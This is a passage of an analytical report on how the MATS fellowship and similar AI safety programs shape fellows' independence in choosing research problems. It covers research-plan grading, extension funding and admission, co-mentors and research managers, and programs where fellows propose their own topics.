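| Winter 2024-25 | 0.23 (72 fellows) | 0.08 (76 fellows) | 0.03 |
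| Summer 2025 | 0.11 (98 fellows) | -0.03 (100 fellows) | -0.04 |
| Winter 2026 | 0.06 (86 fellows) | 0.04 (87 fellows) | 0.04 |

All of these correlations are weak. If plan grades and mentor ratings were unrelated, a sample of 72 fellows would still produce a correlation beyond 0.23 in either direction about one time in twenty. The correlations in the two later cohorts are well within the range that chance would produce. The analysis describes the link with mentor ratings as decreasing across cohorts, but with samples this small, the decline could easily be chance too. Teammates can also share a plan and therefore a grade, so the samples contain fewer independent plans than fellows.

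The analysis describes the correlations with publications as "modest but generally positive", which is too generous, since two of the six are negative and none is above 0.08. The Winter 2026 correlations mean very little, because fellows had about six weeks to publish between the end of the program in late March and the site's date in May.

A weak relationship with mentor ratings is a little surprising, since mentors may have read the plans before they rated the fellows, but the ratings measure somewhat different things. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?*, from the same site, lists their four dimensions as skill in the subject, research execution, knowledge of AI safety, and alignment with the program's mission. A fellow could carry out the mentor's experiments very well and still explain poorly why they matter. The analysis therefore allows that plan grades might measure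 a real ability that mentors' ratings mostly miss, or that they might be mostly noise.

Publications aren't enough to show which of these explanations is right, because a fellow can publish a good paper on a problem that somebody else chose. A more informative test would be whether fellows with high grades for theory of change were more likely to choose their own next problem, but the analysis doesn't include that comparison.

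It recommends keeping the plan as a "forcing function" that makes fellows think about their project when they might otherwise put it off, but not using the grade as a substitute for mentors' evaluations. This is sensible because the correlations are a reason to distrust the grade, but they don't measure what a fellow learns by writing the plan. Ruth would learn about the weak assumption in her theory of change whatever grade she received.

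### Is the plan still compulsory?

MATS used to state clearly that fellows had to write a research plan, but has since been less clear. In its *Frequently Asked Questions* for Winter 2026 applicants, it wrote that they were "required to submit a Research Plan midway through the program". By January 2026, it was telling Summer 2026 applicants that fellows complete two milestones, and that "in the past" the first had been a project proposal or research plan. For Autumn 2026, and again in its *Frequently asked questions* for Winter 2027, it wrote that fellows "traditionally" submit one.

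The Winter 2026 cohort did write plans, since the analysis includes their grades. For later cohorts, MATS describes the plan as customary but doesn't say it is required, perhaps only to leave itself room to change the format.

Fellows who wanted an extension used to need outside funding, so a draft grant application was immediately useful to them. MATS now arranges the funding itself, which weakens one of the original reasons for the plan. If MATS keeps the assignment, it could now make the plan less like a sales pitch, for example by giving points for describing the best alternative project and explaining why the fellow isn't doing it.

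### Written plans in other programs

Outside AI safety, a fellowship at the University of Washington's center for demography and ecology uses a broader document. Its *Mentored research plan* has no required template and covers fellows' strategy for the fellowship project, any other research they are involved in, and their professional development. A fellow whose main project came from a mentor can therefore use the plan to set aside time for their own question, something the MATS rubric doesn't reward.

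MATS's residency for experienced researchers asks for a plan much earlier. Applicants to its Anchor track, a two-year staff position for people developing an independent agenda, submit a brief research plan and theory of change. They also have to show that they can "take ownership of an open-ended problem". Residents work in a series of research blocks. After each block, they submit a summary of their work, the evidence they produced, and their objectives for the next block, which a panel reviews. Residents therefore propose their next steps several times, while a fellow in the main program does so once, in a short outline that earns no separate points.

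AI Safety Camp, where small teams work on a project under a research lead, also asks for a proposal before the work begins. Its template shares much with the MATS plan, including the theory of change, its assumptions, the steps, and possible harms. It also has sections for a backup plan and for the most and least ambitious versions of the project. The organizers offer help with drafts and publish the final version so that potential team members can decide whether to apply.

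At that stage, nobody has spent six weeks writing code, so the lead can still change the question easily. But only the lead gets this practice, because the other team members, usually two to four people, join after someone else has written down the project's purpose and scope.

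## What do fellows decide for themselves in an extension phase?

The main program usually ends before a fellow has to choose what to work on next. Fellows who enter the extension phase get more time and less supervision, so MATS could most easily leave that choice to them in this phase. In January 2026, MATS told applicants that it expects fellows "to pursue their research with high autonomy" by then. That could mean either choosing a new problem or finishing the old one without much help.

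### How the extension works

The extension begins about two weeks after the main program ends. Fellows apply for 6 or 12 months, and MATS arranges funding for their stipend, housing and compute (computing time for experiments on AI models). They work in Berkeley, London or Washington, D.C., or remotely if their mentor endorses it.

For Autumn 2026, MATS (2026) advertised an extension stipend of $7,680 a month plus $8,000 a month for compute. In 2024, some fellows worried about the cost of compute and about depending on grants to pay for it, so the compute budget probably gives fellows more freedom to choose their methods.

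Most of a typical fellow's time at MATS now falls in the extension. MATS reported in January 2026 that about 75% of fellows continue and that the extension accounts for about 60% of all fellows' time. That share fits with those who continue staying for six months. If they all stayed for twelve, it would be over 75%. A fellow who works on a mentor's problem throughout could therefore spend nine to fifteen months on it.

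### From outside grants to program funding

Fellows used to pay for the extension with grants that they won themselves. The table shows how the terms changed.

| Extension | Length | Funding | Main grounds for admission | Accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | About 4 months | Outside grant | Mentor's endorsement, research plan grade, outside funding | 25 of 33 (76%) |
| Spring 2024 | About 4 months | Outside grant | Mentor's endorsement, research plan grade, outside funding | 36 of 50 (72%) |
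| After Winter 2024-25, as advertised | 4 months | Outside grant | Mentor's endorsement, outside funding | Not given |
| After Summer 2025, as advertised | 6 to 12 months | Not given | Mentor's endorsement, double-blind review of the research plan | Not given |
| Recent cohorts | 6 or 12 months | Arranged by MATS | Strong project, mentor's endorsement | About 80% |

In 2023, the grants generally came from the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaking organization. MATS said it valued these grants because they provided an "external evaluation" of the research. In autumn 2024, MATS (2024) still based admission largely on mentors' endorsements and outside funding. By the following spring, MATS (2025) had replaced the funding requirement with a double-blind review of each fellow's plan, in which the fellow and the reviewers don't know each other's identities.

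Between those two announcements, a funder had started paying for the extension as a program. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension* (2024) records a grant of $709,567 in October 2024 to let up to ten mentors and fellows continue their research. It is unclear exactly when the change was complete. MATS's FAQ for Winter 2026 still told applicants to find their own funding for an extension of four to six months, but that page also gave dates from Summer 2025, so parts of it were probably out of date.

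The acceptance rate has changed little, but many more fellows now continue. In 2023, 25 of the 60 fellows in the cohort (42%) went on to the extension. That share rose to 57% the next spring and about 75% by early 2026. Only 33 fellows applied in 2023, and some of the others may not have wanted to spend weeks looking for a grant. MATS has also written that over 80% of all fellows receive an extension, which is hard to reconcile with an 80% acceptance rate among applicants unless nearly everyone applies.

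### Who judges a fellow's direction?

When fellows needed grants, an outside funder read their proposals. A fellow could in principle have proposed a new question, and a grant would have shown that someone besides the mentor thought the question was worth pursuing.

The mentor also had a lot of influence over this decision, so the grant was a less independent check than it seems. In the older FAQ, MATS told applicants that its executive team would ask their mentor for an endorsement, that funders would probably do the same, and that they would "usually defer to their judgment".

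MATS also favored the existing project in what it asked mentors. In Summer 2023, it asked, "how strongly do you support the scholar's research continuing?", where 10 out of 10 meant the mentor would be very disappointed if it didn't. Mentors gave an average score of 8.1, with 18% of projects getting a 10 and 28% a 9. One reader objected that people often give a 7 or 8 when they feel neutral, but a mentor replied that they had given those scores to people they were excited about.

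The larger difficulty is that the question concerns the research more than the fellow. A mentor might think a fellow is ready to choose a problem but that the current project is no longer worth continuing. An honest mentor would then give a low score, which could hurt the fellow's chances of getting time to choose a new problem.

A blind review reduces the influence of a mentor's reputation, but the reviewers still read about the project from the main program. By 2026, MATS had extended blind review to both program milestones, the plan and the final poster. However, plan grades have had little relation to mentors' ratings or later publications.

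Ruth would face this problem if she wanted to spend her extension studying whether models can install repairs, instead of adding programming languages to her mentor's benchmark. In 2024, she could have written a grant application about installation, but she would still have needed her mentor's endorsement. In 2026, she doesn't need to write a grant application, but the reviewers will see a plan and a poster about the benchmark. Under either set of rules, her safest option is to propose adding languages and bring up installation after she is admitted.

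She now has a better chance of acting on it because she has more time. If she finished the benchmark paper in four months, a 12-month extension would leave her eight for something else. She might also find it easier to change direction. Extension fellows used to be accountable to external funders for their progress, and a funder that had paid for a benchmark might have wanted an explanation for the change. MATS now arranges the funding itself and says only that fellows "will be accountable for their research progress".

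A disadvantage of program funding is that a fellow whose mentor and program both dislike an idea no longer has a routine reason to show it to anyone else. The managers of the Long-Term Future Fund have decided to close it, but a new fund with much the same scope is taking applications. Fellows could still apply to it after leaving MATS, but they would have less practice at defending their ideas to strangers.

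### The Spring 2024 extension

MATS has published a detailed study of the extension that followed its Winter 2023-24 program and ran from April to July 2024. About 45% of the 36 fellows worked at the London Initiative for Safe AI, a shared office for safety researchers, 11% worked in Berkeley, and the rest worked remotely.

Sixteen fellows, most based in London, answered a survey near the end of the extension, and 18 took part in a follow-up survey and interviews about five months after it. Around half the cohort is missing from each, and fellows who were doing badly may have been less likely to reply. MATS acknowledged this but reported that the answers matched staff observations and informal conversations with alumni.

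According to the study, all the fellows said the extension gave them more autonomy and dedicated time for research. There were fewer events and commitments, and MATS deliberately imposed little structure. Alumni advised later fellows to prepare for much less contact with their mentors. Some fellows found the freedom isolating, and some had trouble with motivation or productivity, though nobody left early.

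The study also describes a move from an exploratory phase in the main program to an "execution-focused phase" in the extension. So fellows gained autonomy just as most of them stopped looking for new questions. In Bailyn's terms, this seems to have been mainly operational autonomy. They decided how to organize their time, which experiments to finish and how to write up the results. But one fellow, Sara Price, valued the extension because it "gives you more time to explore independently" and collaborate with people in other streams.

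About 75% of fellows published their work in some form, including papers, blog posts and code. According to the study's summary, 57% of those who published had work accepted to a conference, which would be about 43% of all fellows, but according to the body, about 57% of all fellows published a peer-reviewed paper. MATS gives no counts that would show which figure is right. Equal shares of fellows said that their output fell below, met and exceeded their initial goals.

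At the follow-up, 61% were working full-time on AI safety, 22% were doing some safety-related work, and 17% had no job. With 18 respondents, that last figure is three people. The study also groups people by the kind of work they were doing:

- 33% were doing independent research.
- 22% were pursuing a PhD.
- 6% were building their skills in industry, outside AI safety.
- 6% were at technical safety organizations, according to the summary, while the body puts about 17% at "established orgs", perhaps counting a wider range of employers.

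One fellow co-founded Decode Research, which builds interpretability tools. (On its page about the Summer 2024 program, MATS credits the same organization to that cohort.)

Six fellows were doing independent research, which requires them to choose their own problems, but some may have been independent because nobody had hired them. Most of these fellows had been aiming for something else. In the exit survey, about 43% named an existing safety organization as their first choice, and almost all had one among their top two choices. MATS found no clear case of someone who had planned to join a frontier lab, a company that builds the most advanced AI models, and succeeded. Several people were doing independent research, or were otherwise between positions, while they looked for a permanent job.

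At least 60% of fellows also left uncertain about their career direction. Their questions included which research agendas were most promising and, for a few, whether an employer would give them enough flexibility to set their research direction. It is reasonable for fellows to ask which agenda deserves several years of work. But they had already spent more than six months in the program, and it would have been useful to know how many had tested a second problem to try to answer that question.

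### A new problem or the old one?

Most fellows seem to have used the extension to finish what they had started. Almost all fellows in the Spring 2024 study wanted to continue because they were excited about their existing research. MATS reported that these fellows felt they had just begun to build momentum during the ten-week program and were far from having strong results to publish. MATS had also planned for this in the 2023 extension, when it expected fellows to turn their projects into publications, usually their first.

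Conference deadlines made it harder for fellows to switch to a new problem. Submissions to NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, were due on May 22, just over seven weeks after the extension began. The deadline for an interpretability workshop at another large conference came a week later. These deadlines influenced what many fellows focused on, and a fellow who started on a new question in April would have had little chance of meeting either one. MATS has since considered adding soft milestones aligned with conference deadlines. This would probably help fellows finish more papers, but it would also give them another reason to stay with their old problem.

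Fellows had good reasons to want a paper. At the end of the Winter 2023-24 program, over 60% of them told MATS that their publication record was an obstacle to a career in the field. Finishing a project also requires deciding whether the evidence is strong enough, which objections need another experiment, and when to stop. A fellow who drops every project after ten weeks never learns to make these decisions. A published paper may also persuade a funder or employer to trust the fellow to choose a problem later.

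MATS's program descriptions also emphasize continuity. *Autumn 2026* states that fellows in the Anthropic stream frequently receive funding and continued mentorship after MATS "to complete their research project". For Summer 2026, MATS described the extension as a chance for some fellows to keep working with a mentor or research group. MATS may still allow fellows to take up a new question, but neither description offers this.

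In *Neel Nanda MATS Applications Open*, Nanda tells applicants that fellows often extend for 3 to 12 months to finish their paper and "sometimes publish a second". A second paper requires at least a new sub-question, and by then the fellow has watched Nanda judge problems for several months. He says a supervisor's main role is to lend fellows research taste while they develop their own. If this works, fellows should need less help the second time. The advertisement doesn't say who usually picks the second problem.

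At least one fellow planned to work on more than one project during an extension. Longterm Wiki's *6 months of funding for MATS 5.0 extension*, a copy of a Long-Term Future Fund entry, lists a grant to Aengus Lynch for two projects, one on latent adversarial training (a way of making a model more robust by disturbing its internal signals during training) and one on "persona explainability". The entry gives only a title for the grant, so it's unclear whether Lynch conceived either project or whether both grew out of the main program.

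Choosing a good follow-up also depends on knowing what others have tried. In the Spring 2024 study, MATS described a group of new fellows who were extending an earlier fellow's research, but nobody had put them in touch with that person. An early conversation could have saved them several weeks. A mentor usually knows who has worked on a question before, so fellows who choose for themselves need another way to find out.

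None of these examples is a well-documented case of an extension fellow dropping the mentor's problem and choosing a new one. Such cases may well have occurred without being recorded, because MATS's study counted publications and jobs, not changes of problem. MATS could find out fairly easily by asking each fellow at the end of the extension which projects they worked on, when each began and who first proposed it.

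### Later extensions

MATS (2026) provides newer figures from an alumni survey in the third quarter of 2025. *MATS fellow selection*, published on an unsigned site, analyzes 106 of the responses and groups people by the last part of the program they attended. Extension fellows can therefore be compared with people who appear from the survey to have left after the main program.

| Main program | Left after main program: any publication | Left after main program: top conference paper | Extension: any publication | Extension: top conference paper |
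|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023-24 | 100% of 6 | 67% | 100% of 4 | 75% |
| Summer 2024 | 64% of 11 | 36% | 83% of 12 | 50% |
| Winter 2024-25 | 70% of 10 | 30% | 75% of 20 | 30% |
| Summer 2025 | 40% of 15 | 13% | 33% of 18 | 22% |

Summer 2024 fellows who did the extension were somewhat more likely to have published than those who didn't, but two more publishing alumni in the latter group would nearly have closed the gap. For Winter 2024-25, there is almost no difference. The Summer 2025 extension had barely started when the survey went out, so that cohort's figures don't reflect it. MATS also admitted fellows to the extension partly for the strength of their research, so they might have published more even without the additional months.

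The share of extension fellows who reported receiving funding after MATS fell from 83% for Summer 2024 to 30% for Winter 2024-25. The share also fell among those who left after the main program, from 45% to 30%. The more recent alumni had had less time to win a grant, so the drop among extension fellows may not mean that they no longer needed grants of their own.

The survey's employment figures are less useful. All four respondents from the Spring 2024 extension are listed as working at both AI safety organizations and frontier labs, and for every cohort the two shares add up to well over 100%. Either the categories overlap heavily or the coding is wrong. Because the survey overrepresents successful alumni, MATS treats the results as an upper bound on the program's impact.

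### Extensions in other programs

Other fellowships offer extra time, usually on less definite terms. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week fellowship in London, wrote in 2025 that it was "excited to explore support for research extensions" for particularly strong projects. Fellows there apply to work with specific mentors, partly so that projects are well scoped from the start. If extensions depend on a project's strength, a fellow has little reason to question its premise in week seven.

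Anthropic planned its original fellowship as a six-month pilot for 10 to 15 people. A later posting offers four months "with possible extension". Projects in that program have to fit Anthropic's research priorities, so an extension probably gives fellows more time but not much room to work outside those priorities.

Teams at AI Safety Camp have sometimes continued their work with outside funding, much as MATS fellows used to. AI Safety Camp reported that projects in its 2025 program, which ran from January to April, led to grants for follow-up research. A team that applies for such a grant has to decide what the follow-up should be and persuade a funder who had no part in the original project to support it.

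The MATS residency for experienced researchers comes closest to an extension built around the researcher's own agenda. MATS plans to take up to 30 residents a year. Residents on the two-year Anchor track who are making strong progress have a review after 12 months, where MATS gives them feedback on the next 12 months. Another track, Bridge, is open to MATS alumni who are temporarily unable to join a frontier lab, as several of the Spring 2024 fellows were. But it requires a research record, so a newcomer who spent a year finishing a mentor's project may need the resulting paper to get in.

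## Do co-mentors and research managers loosen dependence on one mentor?

A fellow who wants an extension needs the mentor's endorsement, so the fellow most needs to impress the person best able to help with a failing project. Rocket and colleagues warned that this gives fellows a reason to hide their problems, because mentors evaluate them for progress within MATS and possibly for outside grantmakers. In Winter 2023-24, mentors rated their fellows halfway through the program, partly on how well they could judge a research direction. A fellow who felt lost in week four might reasonably have kept quiet until the ratings were finished. Fellows have the same reason to defer to their mentors, so Ruth's safest plan for getting an extension was to stay with her mentor's benchmark.

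Many fellows have nobody besides their mentor who knows their work as well. In Summer 2023, 61% of MATS fellows said that at least half the program's value came from their mentor. But mentors have little time. The following winter, the median fellow communicated with theirs for two hours a week. Some programs therefore add a co-mentor, who supervises the project alongside the primary mentor. MATS also gives most fellows a research manager.

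### A second mentor

According to MATS, supervisors in the Anthropic stream who want to join a project that someone else pitched can become co-mentors. They attend meetings as needed and give feedback throughout the program, and some are as involved as the primary mentor. The fellow gets more advice, but the primary mentor, who proposed the question, still has the main say at key milestones. Since the co-mentors wanted to join, they probably like the question too, and are more likely to suggest a better experiment than a different project.

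Clear authority at least protects fellows from conflicting orders. One fellow in Winter 2023-24 had two mentors with very different expectations. The first wanted the fellow to write code without asking about the larger purpose, but the fellow didn't realize this soon enough. The second was easier to get along with but left the research direction so open that the fellow felt "mostly on my own". Neither mentor helped the fellow much in thinking about direction, and the fellow counted mentorship as only a small part of the program's value.

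The Alignment Research Center expects most of its fellows to work on several projects, and some to work with several mentors. A typical fellow spends about a quarter of their time collaborating with other researchers or learning about their work. Working on several projects probably gives fellows more choice than an extra adviser on a single project would, because someone who has worked on two problems can compare them. But the center's researchers share a broad approach, so a fellow who came to doubt that mathematical explanations of neural networks would make AI safer might find few allies there.

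A second supervisor may also depend on the mentor. In the stream on pandemic modeling, fellows work closely with a postdoctoral researcher or PhD student from the mentor's group, who gives them feedback about once a week. A junior colleague may be easier to approach with a basic question, but would find it hard to side with a fellow against the head of the group.

Suppose Ruth had a co-mentor who once ran a hospital's computer network. In week two, he could have told her that hospitals often have the repairs they need but are afraid to install them. Her doubt would have come a month earlier, before other fellows were building on her code, and he could have helped her raise it with her mentor. But if her mentor still wanted the repair results and the co-mentor wanted installation tests, Ruth might have tried to do both in the same twelve weeks.

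A co-mentor therefore widens a fellow's choice mainly by offering another problem or by persuading the primary mentor to accept a different one. A co-mentor who only comments on drafts is another person to satisfy, but can write a reference because they know the fellow's work. These judgments rest on program descriptions and one unhappy fellow's experience. MATS's surveys of its Summer 2023 and Winter 2023-24 programs don't compare fellows who had one mentor with fellows who had several.

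### From confidential coaching to weekly reports

In Summer 2023, MATS's Scholar Support service had five coaches who met one-to-one with any fellow who booked a meeting. The coaches discussed research strategy, productivity, careers and communication, and could help a fellow choose between research directions. They did not share what they heard with anyone who evaluated fellows, including mentors, so a fellow could admit to a weakness without risking an endorsement.

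A reader of the program's results found this idea new and interesting. The reader thought fellows should ideally be able to trust evaluators with such information, but wasn't sure how to achieve that. In the meantime, the reader suggested giving mentors anonymized figures on how often fellows had various problems.

Forty-nine of the 60 fellows booked at least one meeting, but ten of them accounted for half of the hours. The 28 who left written comments most often mentioned career advice and help prioritizing tasks. None of the categories Rocket and colleagues listed was about choosing a research problem. One fellow mentioned "project selection" when explaining why the coaching was worth as much as a $40,000 grant, but the median fellow valued it at $750.

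MATS then began to doubt that the benefits of strict confidentiality outweighed its drawbacks. Mentors would benefit from knowing how their fellows were doing, and staff could help fellows more if they understood what the mentors wanted, especially when a mentor's research direction changed during the program. Under the coaching system, two fellows with the same mentor could also see different coaches, which made shared problems hard to spot.

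During the extension that autumn, MATS tried a different arrangement with Ethan Perez, a mentor from Anthropic. A staff member held a compulsory weekly check-in with each of Perez's fellows and sent Perez a written summary. The staff member asked how the project was going, what was holding it up, whether the fellow's computing needs had changed, and whether the fellow had feedback for Perez. None of these questions was directly about whether the problem was still worth working on, though a fellow could bring that up in answer to the first. Perez was delighted and said the notes provided "almost all of the value" of his own check-ins with fellows.

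For Winter 2023-24, MATS replaced most of its coaching with this model of research management. It had planned to pass information to mentors only with the fellow's consent.

### What fellows and mentors reported

Of the 56 fellows who answered the final survey that winter, 92% had met a research manager at least once. The table compares their answers with those about coaching the previous summer.

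| Measure | Coaching: fellows | Research management: fellows | Research management: mentors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average likelihood of recommending it | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.9 out of 10 | 7.7 out of 10 |
| Median value, as an equivalent grant | $750 | $1,000 | $3,000 |
| Median productive hours gained | 8 over 8 weeks | 10 over 10 weeks | 4 over 10 weeks |
| Median increase in work accomplished | Not reported | 10% | 10% |

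Fellows gave the two services the same average rating, and the median fellow credited each with about one extra productive hour a week. So ending strict confidentiality doesn't seem to have made the service much better or worse for the typical fellow. But the comparison is rough, because the coaching figures come only from fellows who chose to use it and, judging by the published total and average, only about 30 of them answered the question about hours.

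Mentors put a higher value on research management than fellows did. MATS suggested this might be because mentors earn more or value their working time more highly. The support was also new to mentors, since the coaches had not usually met with them.

MATS also asked fellows whether their mentor could have given the same help, and whether the mentor would have spent the extra time if asked. Only 7%, or about four people, thought their mentor would probably or certainly have done better. Of the mentors who answered the same questions, 57% said they probably wouldn't have spent the time. This is good evidence that research managers mostly added to what mentors did.

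The estimates of work accomplished are less reliable, because fellows don't know how much they would have done without a manager. Their average estimate that winter was 14%. A MATS research manager later put the average at 18%, but thought it "plausible but not obvious" that such numbers could be taken at face value.

None of these measures shows who chooses the research problem. If a manager helped Ruth finish her repair tests a week early, she would report getting more done, even though her mentor had picked the problem and would pick the next one. She might report getting less done if the manager helped her see in week three that she should drop the benchmark.

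One fellow was grateful for "a space to question what I was working on", and another said their research manager had encouraged them to think about the theory of change and the reasons for their research direction. A mentor said research management had mostly helped to gauge how a fellow felt about the project's direction, and that mentor and fellow would probably have chosen the same direction without it, but more slowly.

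### Does reporting to the mentor reduce independence?

A fellow could tell a confidential coach that the mentor's project was a waste of time. Saying the same thing to a research manager is riskier, because the manager also talks to the mentor. Some mentors valued the manager's reports, and one liked having "a check if there's anything [my scholar] doesn't say directly to me". A fellow who knows about this check may become more careful with the manager too.

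Fellows may also get less practice at speaking for themselves. In an online discussion of the role, one reader suggested that managers should stop writing reports as a program went on and help fellows write their own, since researchers need to learn how to handle a supervisor. A research manager agreed that the skill was important but thought fellows had too little time during the ten-week program, and that it would be better to teach it in the extension or in a workshop near the end of the main program. This manager already helped fellows prepare for meetings with their supervisors, and had at one time let them edit the reports before Perez saw them.

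MATS argued for research management on the grounds that fellows are sometimes reluctant to tell their mentors what they need. When every fellow has a manager by default, nobody has to worry about how a request will look. A manager can also raise complaints that a fellow would rather not make in person. One mentor switched from group meetings to individual ones after a manager passed on what fellows had said, a change that a confidential coach could not have arranged.

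For ordinary difficulties such as bad meetings, slow feedback or too little computing time, MATS's argument seems stronger. It is weaker when a fellow doubts the research problem itself. If Ruth trusted her manager, she could mention her doubt in week four and ask the manager to find out whether her mentor would consider a change. If she didn't, she would talk about her code instead, and under the new system she would no longer have a coach to tell. Fellows could still see a community manager about a conflict with a mentor, and MATS tried to keep those conversations separate from evaluation where appropriate. But the community manager's job was fellows' wellbeing, and a fellow can disagree with a mentor about research without the two being in conflict.

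Much therefore depends on how managers treat what they hear. Cameron Holmes, who became a research manager in MATS's London office at the start of 2025, writes in *About my Job* that a manager's core responsibility is to the fellows. Holmes advocated for their interests and removed anything sensitive from meeting notes before mentors saw them. This restores some of the old confidentiality, although Holmes was writing in a personal capacity and other managers may decide differently what to share.

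Managers can also gain a stake in the project. MATS's *Research Manager* job description, updated in October 2026, allows a manager to join the research team in a supporting role, and some managers have co-authored the papers they supported. Such a manager understands the work better, which should please mentors, since 40% of those with managers in Winter 2023-24 suggested that their manager could have more research experience. But a co-author has a reason to want the paper finished, and may be slower to encourage a fellow who wants to abandon it.

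### When the mentor steps back

MATS found that research managers were more helpful in the Spring 2024 extension than in the main program. It attributed much of the difference to mentors being less involved and fellows being expected to work more independently. The surveys and interviews behind this finding reached only about half the fellows, but the explanation makes sense. A fellow who sees a mentor twice a week may not need to discuss next week's plan with a research manager, while a fellow working alone in London may have no other regular meeting in which to discuss it.

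Fellows in the extension valued help with setting and prioritizing research directions, accountability, and emotional support. Some needed very little help. Others, especially those who had rarely worked with a manager before, weren't sure what to ask for, and MATS concluded that managers should sometimes be more directive with them. That could help a fellow who is stuck, but a fellow who simply follows the manager's instructions depends on the manager instead of the mentor.

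Holmes, whose account mostly covers the extension, tried to avoid this by asking questions. In weekly meetings of about half an hour, Holmes challenged fellows' plans, theories of change and conclusions, and found that this often worked without a deep technical understanding of the project. Holmes was inclined to be supportive, so challenging fellows took some effort, but Holmes had seen that too little criticism early on could leave a fellow running uninformative experiments. Managers occasionally gave their own view on whether a direction was tractable or served the aims of AI safety, which Holmes calls "pseudo-mentorship", but most of this guidance came from mentors.

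At MATS, a mentor normally chooses a fellow before the fellow gets a research manager. ERA, a ten-week AI safety fellowship in Cambridge, England, reverses this order. According to ERA, staff first discuss an accepted fellow's background, goals and initial research directions. The research manager then makes the final match with a primary mentor, taking the fellow's suggestions seriously. ERA can sometimes arrange extra advisers for a project that spans several fields. The fellow depends on the manager's judgment for the match, but has at least started to define the research before getting a mentor.

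## What happens when fellows bring their own problems?

Projects at MATS often come from the mentor, but ERA doesn't require this, so it can admit a fellow before finding them a mentor.

Several other programs start with the fellow's topic. Each has to decide when a supervisor should join and how to stop a fellow from spending three months on a hopeless idea. ERA's *About the Fellowship* and GovAI's *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track* give the current rules for two in-person programs in England. Apart Research's *A Global AI Safety Research Community* describes a remote, part-time fellowship for people who did well at a weekend hackathon. PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems) runs a summer fellowship for researchers from other fields, and Nora and Dusan, who organized it in 2023, wrote a retrospective. Refine was a three-month program that Conjecture,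 an AI safety company in London, ran once, in 2022.

| Program | Who proposes the topic | When a supervisor joins | How the program screens |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERA | The fellow, with help from staff after admission | After admission, before the program starts | Essay questions, two interviews, references |
| GovAI research track | The fellow, after two weeks of exploring the field | Before the fellow settles on a proposal | Written application, reasoning test, paid work test, interview, references |
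| Apart Fellowship | A fellow or team, starting from a hackathon project | No regular mentor; staff manage projects and experts advise occasionally | Quality of the hackathon project and later work |
| PIBBSS (2023) | Fellow and mentor together, or the fellow alone | Most fellows had a mentor; a handful had none | Higher bar for fellows without a mentor |
| Refine (2022) | The fellow, after a month of studying the field | No mentor; the organizer gave feedback | Application and work task |

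### Help with a fellow's own question

ERA's job description for the person overseeing mentor matching includes making sure every fellow has an outside mentor before the program starts. Fellows can therefore develop a direction between the offer and the first day, before anyone has written code. If Ruth had applied with her question about whether models can install repairs, ERA could have looked for a mentor who had run a hospital's computer network.

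ERA's *Our Summer 2025 Fellows* lists 30 people, and many of their projects seem to have grown out of earlier jobs or studies. A former employee of the International Atomic Energy Agency looked at how the agency's tools for checking on nuclear programs might apply to AI. A lawyer and engineer worked on a benchmark for breaches of American fair housing law. A scholar of armed groups studied how terrorists use AI, and Chris Leong continued research on AI advisers that he had earlier led at AI Safety Camp. A single group of mentors probably wouldn't have offered all of these projects. But ERA gives only titles and biographies, so staff or mentors may have suggested some of the questions.

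GovAI gives its fellows two weeks to explore AI governance before they settle on a proposal. A supervisor comments on the idea, and research managers help fellows decide which project and what kind of output would be most valuable. One of GovAI's four selection criteria is judgment, which it defines as the ability to prioritize between research directions and a good sense of which are feasible. Applicants can qualify by showing signs that they could develop these strengths.

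Two weeks is about a sixth of the program, which is a long time to go without a project. But that time would have helped Ruth, who could have talked to people who defend company networks before choosing one. Her question might have become why hospitals are so slow to install fixes that already exist, which is a reasonable topic for a governance researcher.

Apart tests the idea and the person together. It holds a hackathon roughly every month, where participants have a weekend to turn an idea into a short research report. Apart usually invites the best 5 to 20% of projects into a program called Studio. Participants spend two or three weeks polishing their write-up, then about five weeks trying variations on the idea and writing a proposal. About 40% of them go on to the Fellowship, which lasts 12 to 24 weeks. If the same share of Studio projects advances, 2 to 8% of hackathon projects reach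 the Fellowship.

The fellow's choice is somewhat limited because each hackathon has a theme and an idea must produce something worth showing within about 48 hours. Ruth could probably have built a small test of whether a model that installs a repair on a dummy server keeps it running. Someone with a slow theoretical question would have had a harder time. The Studio partly makes up for this, since participants can change the direction of their idea before they write the proposal. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* tells participants that it is up to them "to take initiative in directing your project".

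By November 2025, Apart Research had received 485 hackathon reports and supported 105 fellows, who had produced 22 peer-reviewed publications. These figures don't give a success rate, because fellows work in teams and some were still writing their papers. Fellows keep working or studying during the fellowship, and Apart doesn't normally pay them a stipend. It asks for at least 10 hours a week, so a fellow's project may get only a quarter of the weekly hours that a MATS project gets.

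### Working without a mentor

PIBBSS mostly admits PhD students, postdocs and people with similar experience who study intelligent behavior outside AI. Its 18 fellows in 2023 included an assistant professor of law and a researcher who had studied army ants. Most of the 11 mentors had one fellow and some had two, while a few fellows pursued their own research without a mentor.

Nora and Dusan let a fellow work alone only if they were excited about the proposed direction and had enough evidence that the fellow could work independently. They concluded afterwards that this had essentially worked well and could partly relieve the field's shortage of mentors, but they did not report these fellows' results separately. Since they chose fellows they expected to manage alone, even excellent results would be weak evidence of how a typical fellow would do.

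A PIBBSS fellow with a mentor could also have a lot of control. One mentor recalled having only a general excitement about the overlap between neuroscience and interpretability. The fellow turned this into several project ideas, chose one of the most promising and carried it out. In their meetings, the fellow mostly described the week's findings, and the mentor offered encouragement, resources and introductions. Another mentor said a project had gone about as well as possible with "very little effort from me in terms of guidance". The organizers picked these quotations for a public retrospective, so other mentors may have had less positive experiences.

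Fellows without a mentor still had colleagues and deadlines. In 2023 PIBBSS introduced three project reports, due at the start, middle and end of the program. Fellows described their goal, plan, theory of change and progress, and wrote a pre-mortem, in which they imagined that the project had failed and explained why. The first report came early enough for fellows to act on it, unlike the midway research plan at MATS. PIBBSS organizers also met fellows occasionally and commented on drafts.

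Nora and Dusan were much more excited about the 2023 research than the 2022 research. They partly credited the reports and their own closer attention to output. But the 2023 fellows also averaged about three more years of research experience and, unlike the 2022 fellows, spent six weeks together in an office in Prague. Any of these changes could have improved the work, and experience seems at least as likely an explanation as the reports.

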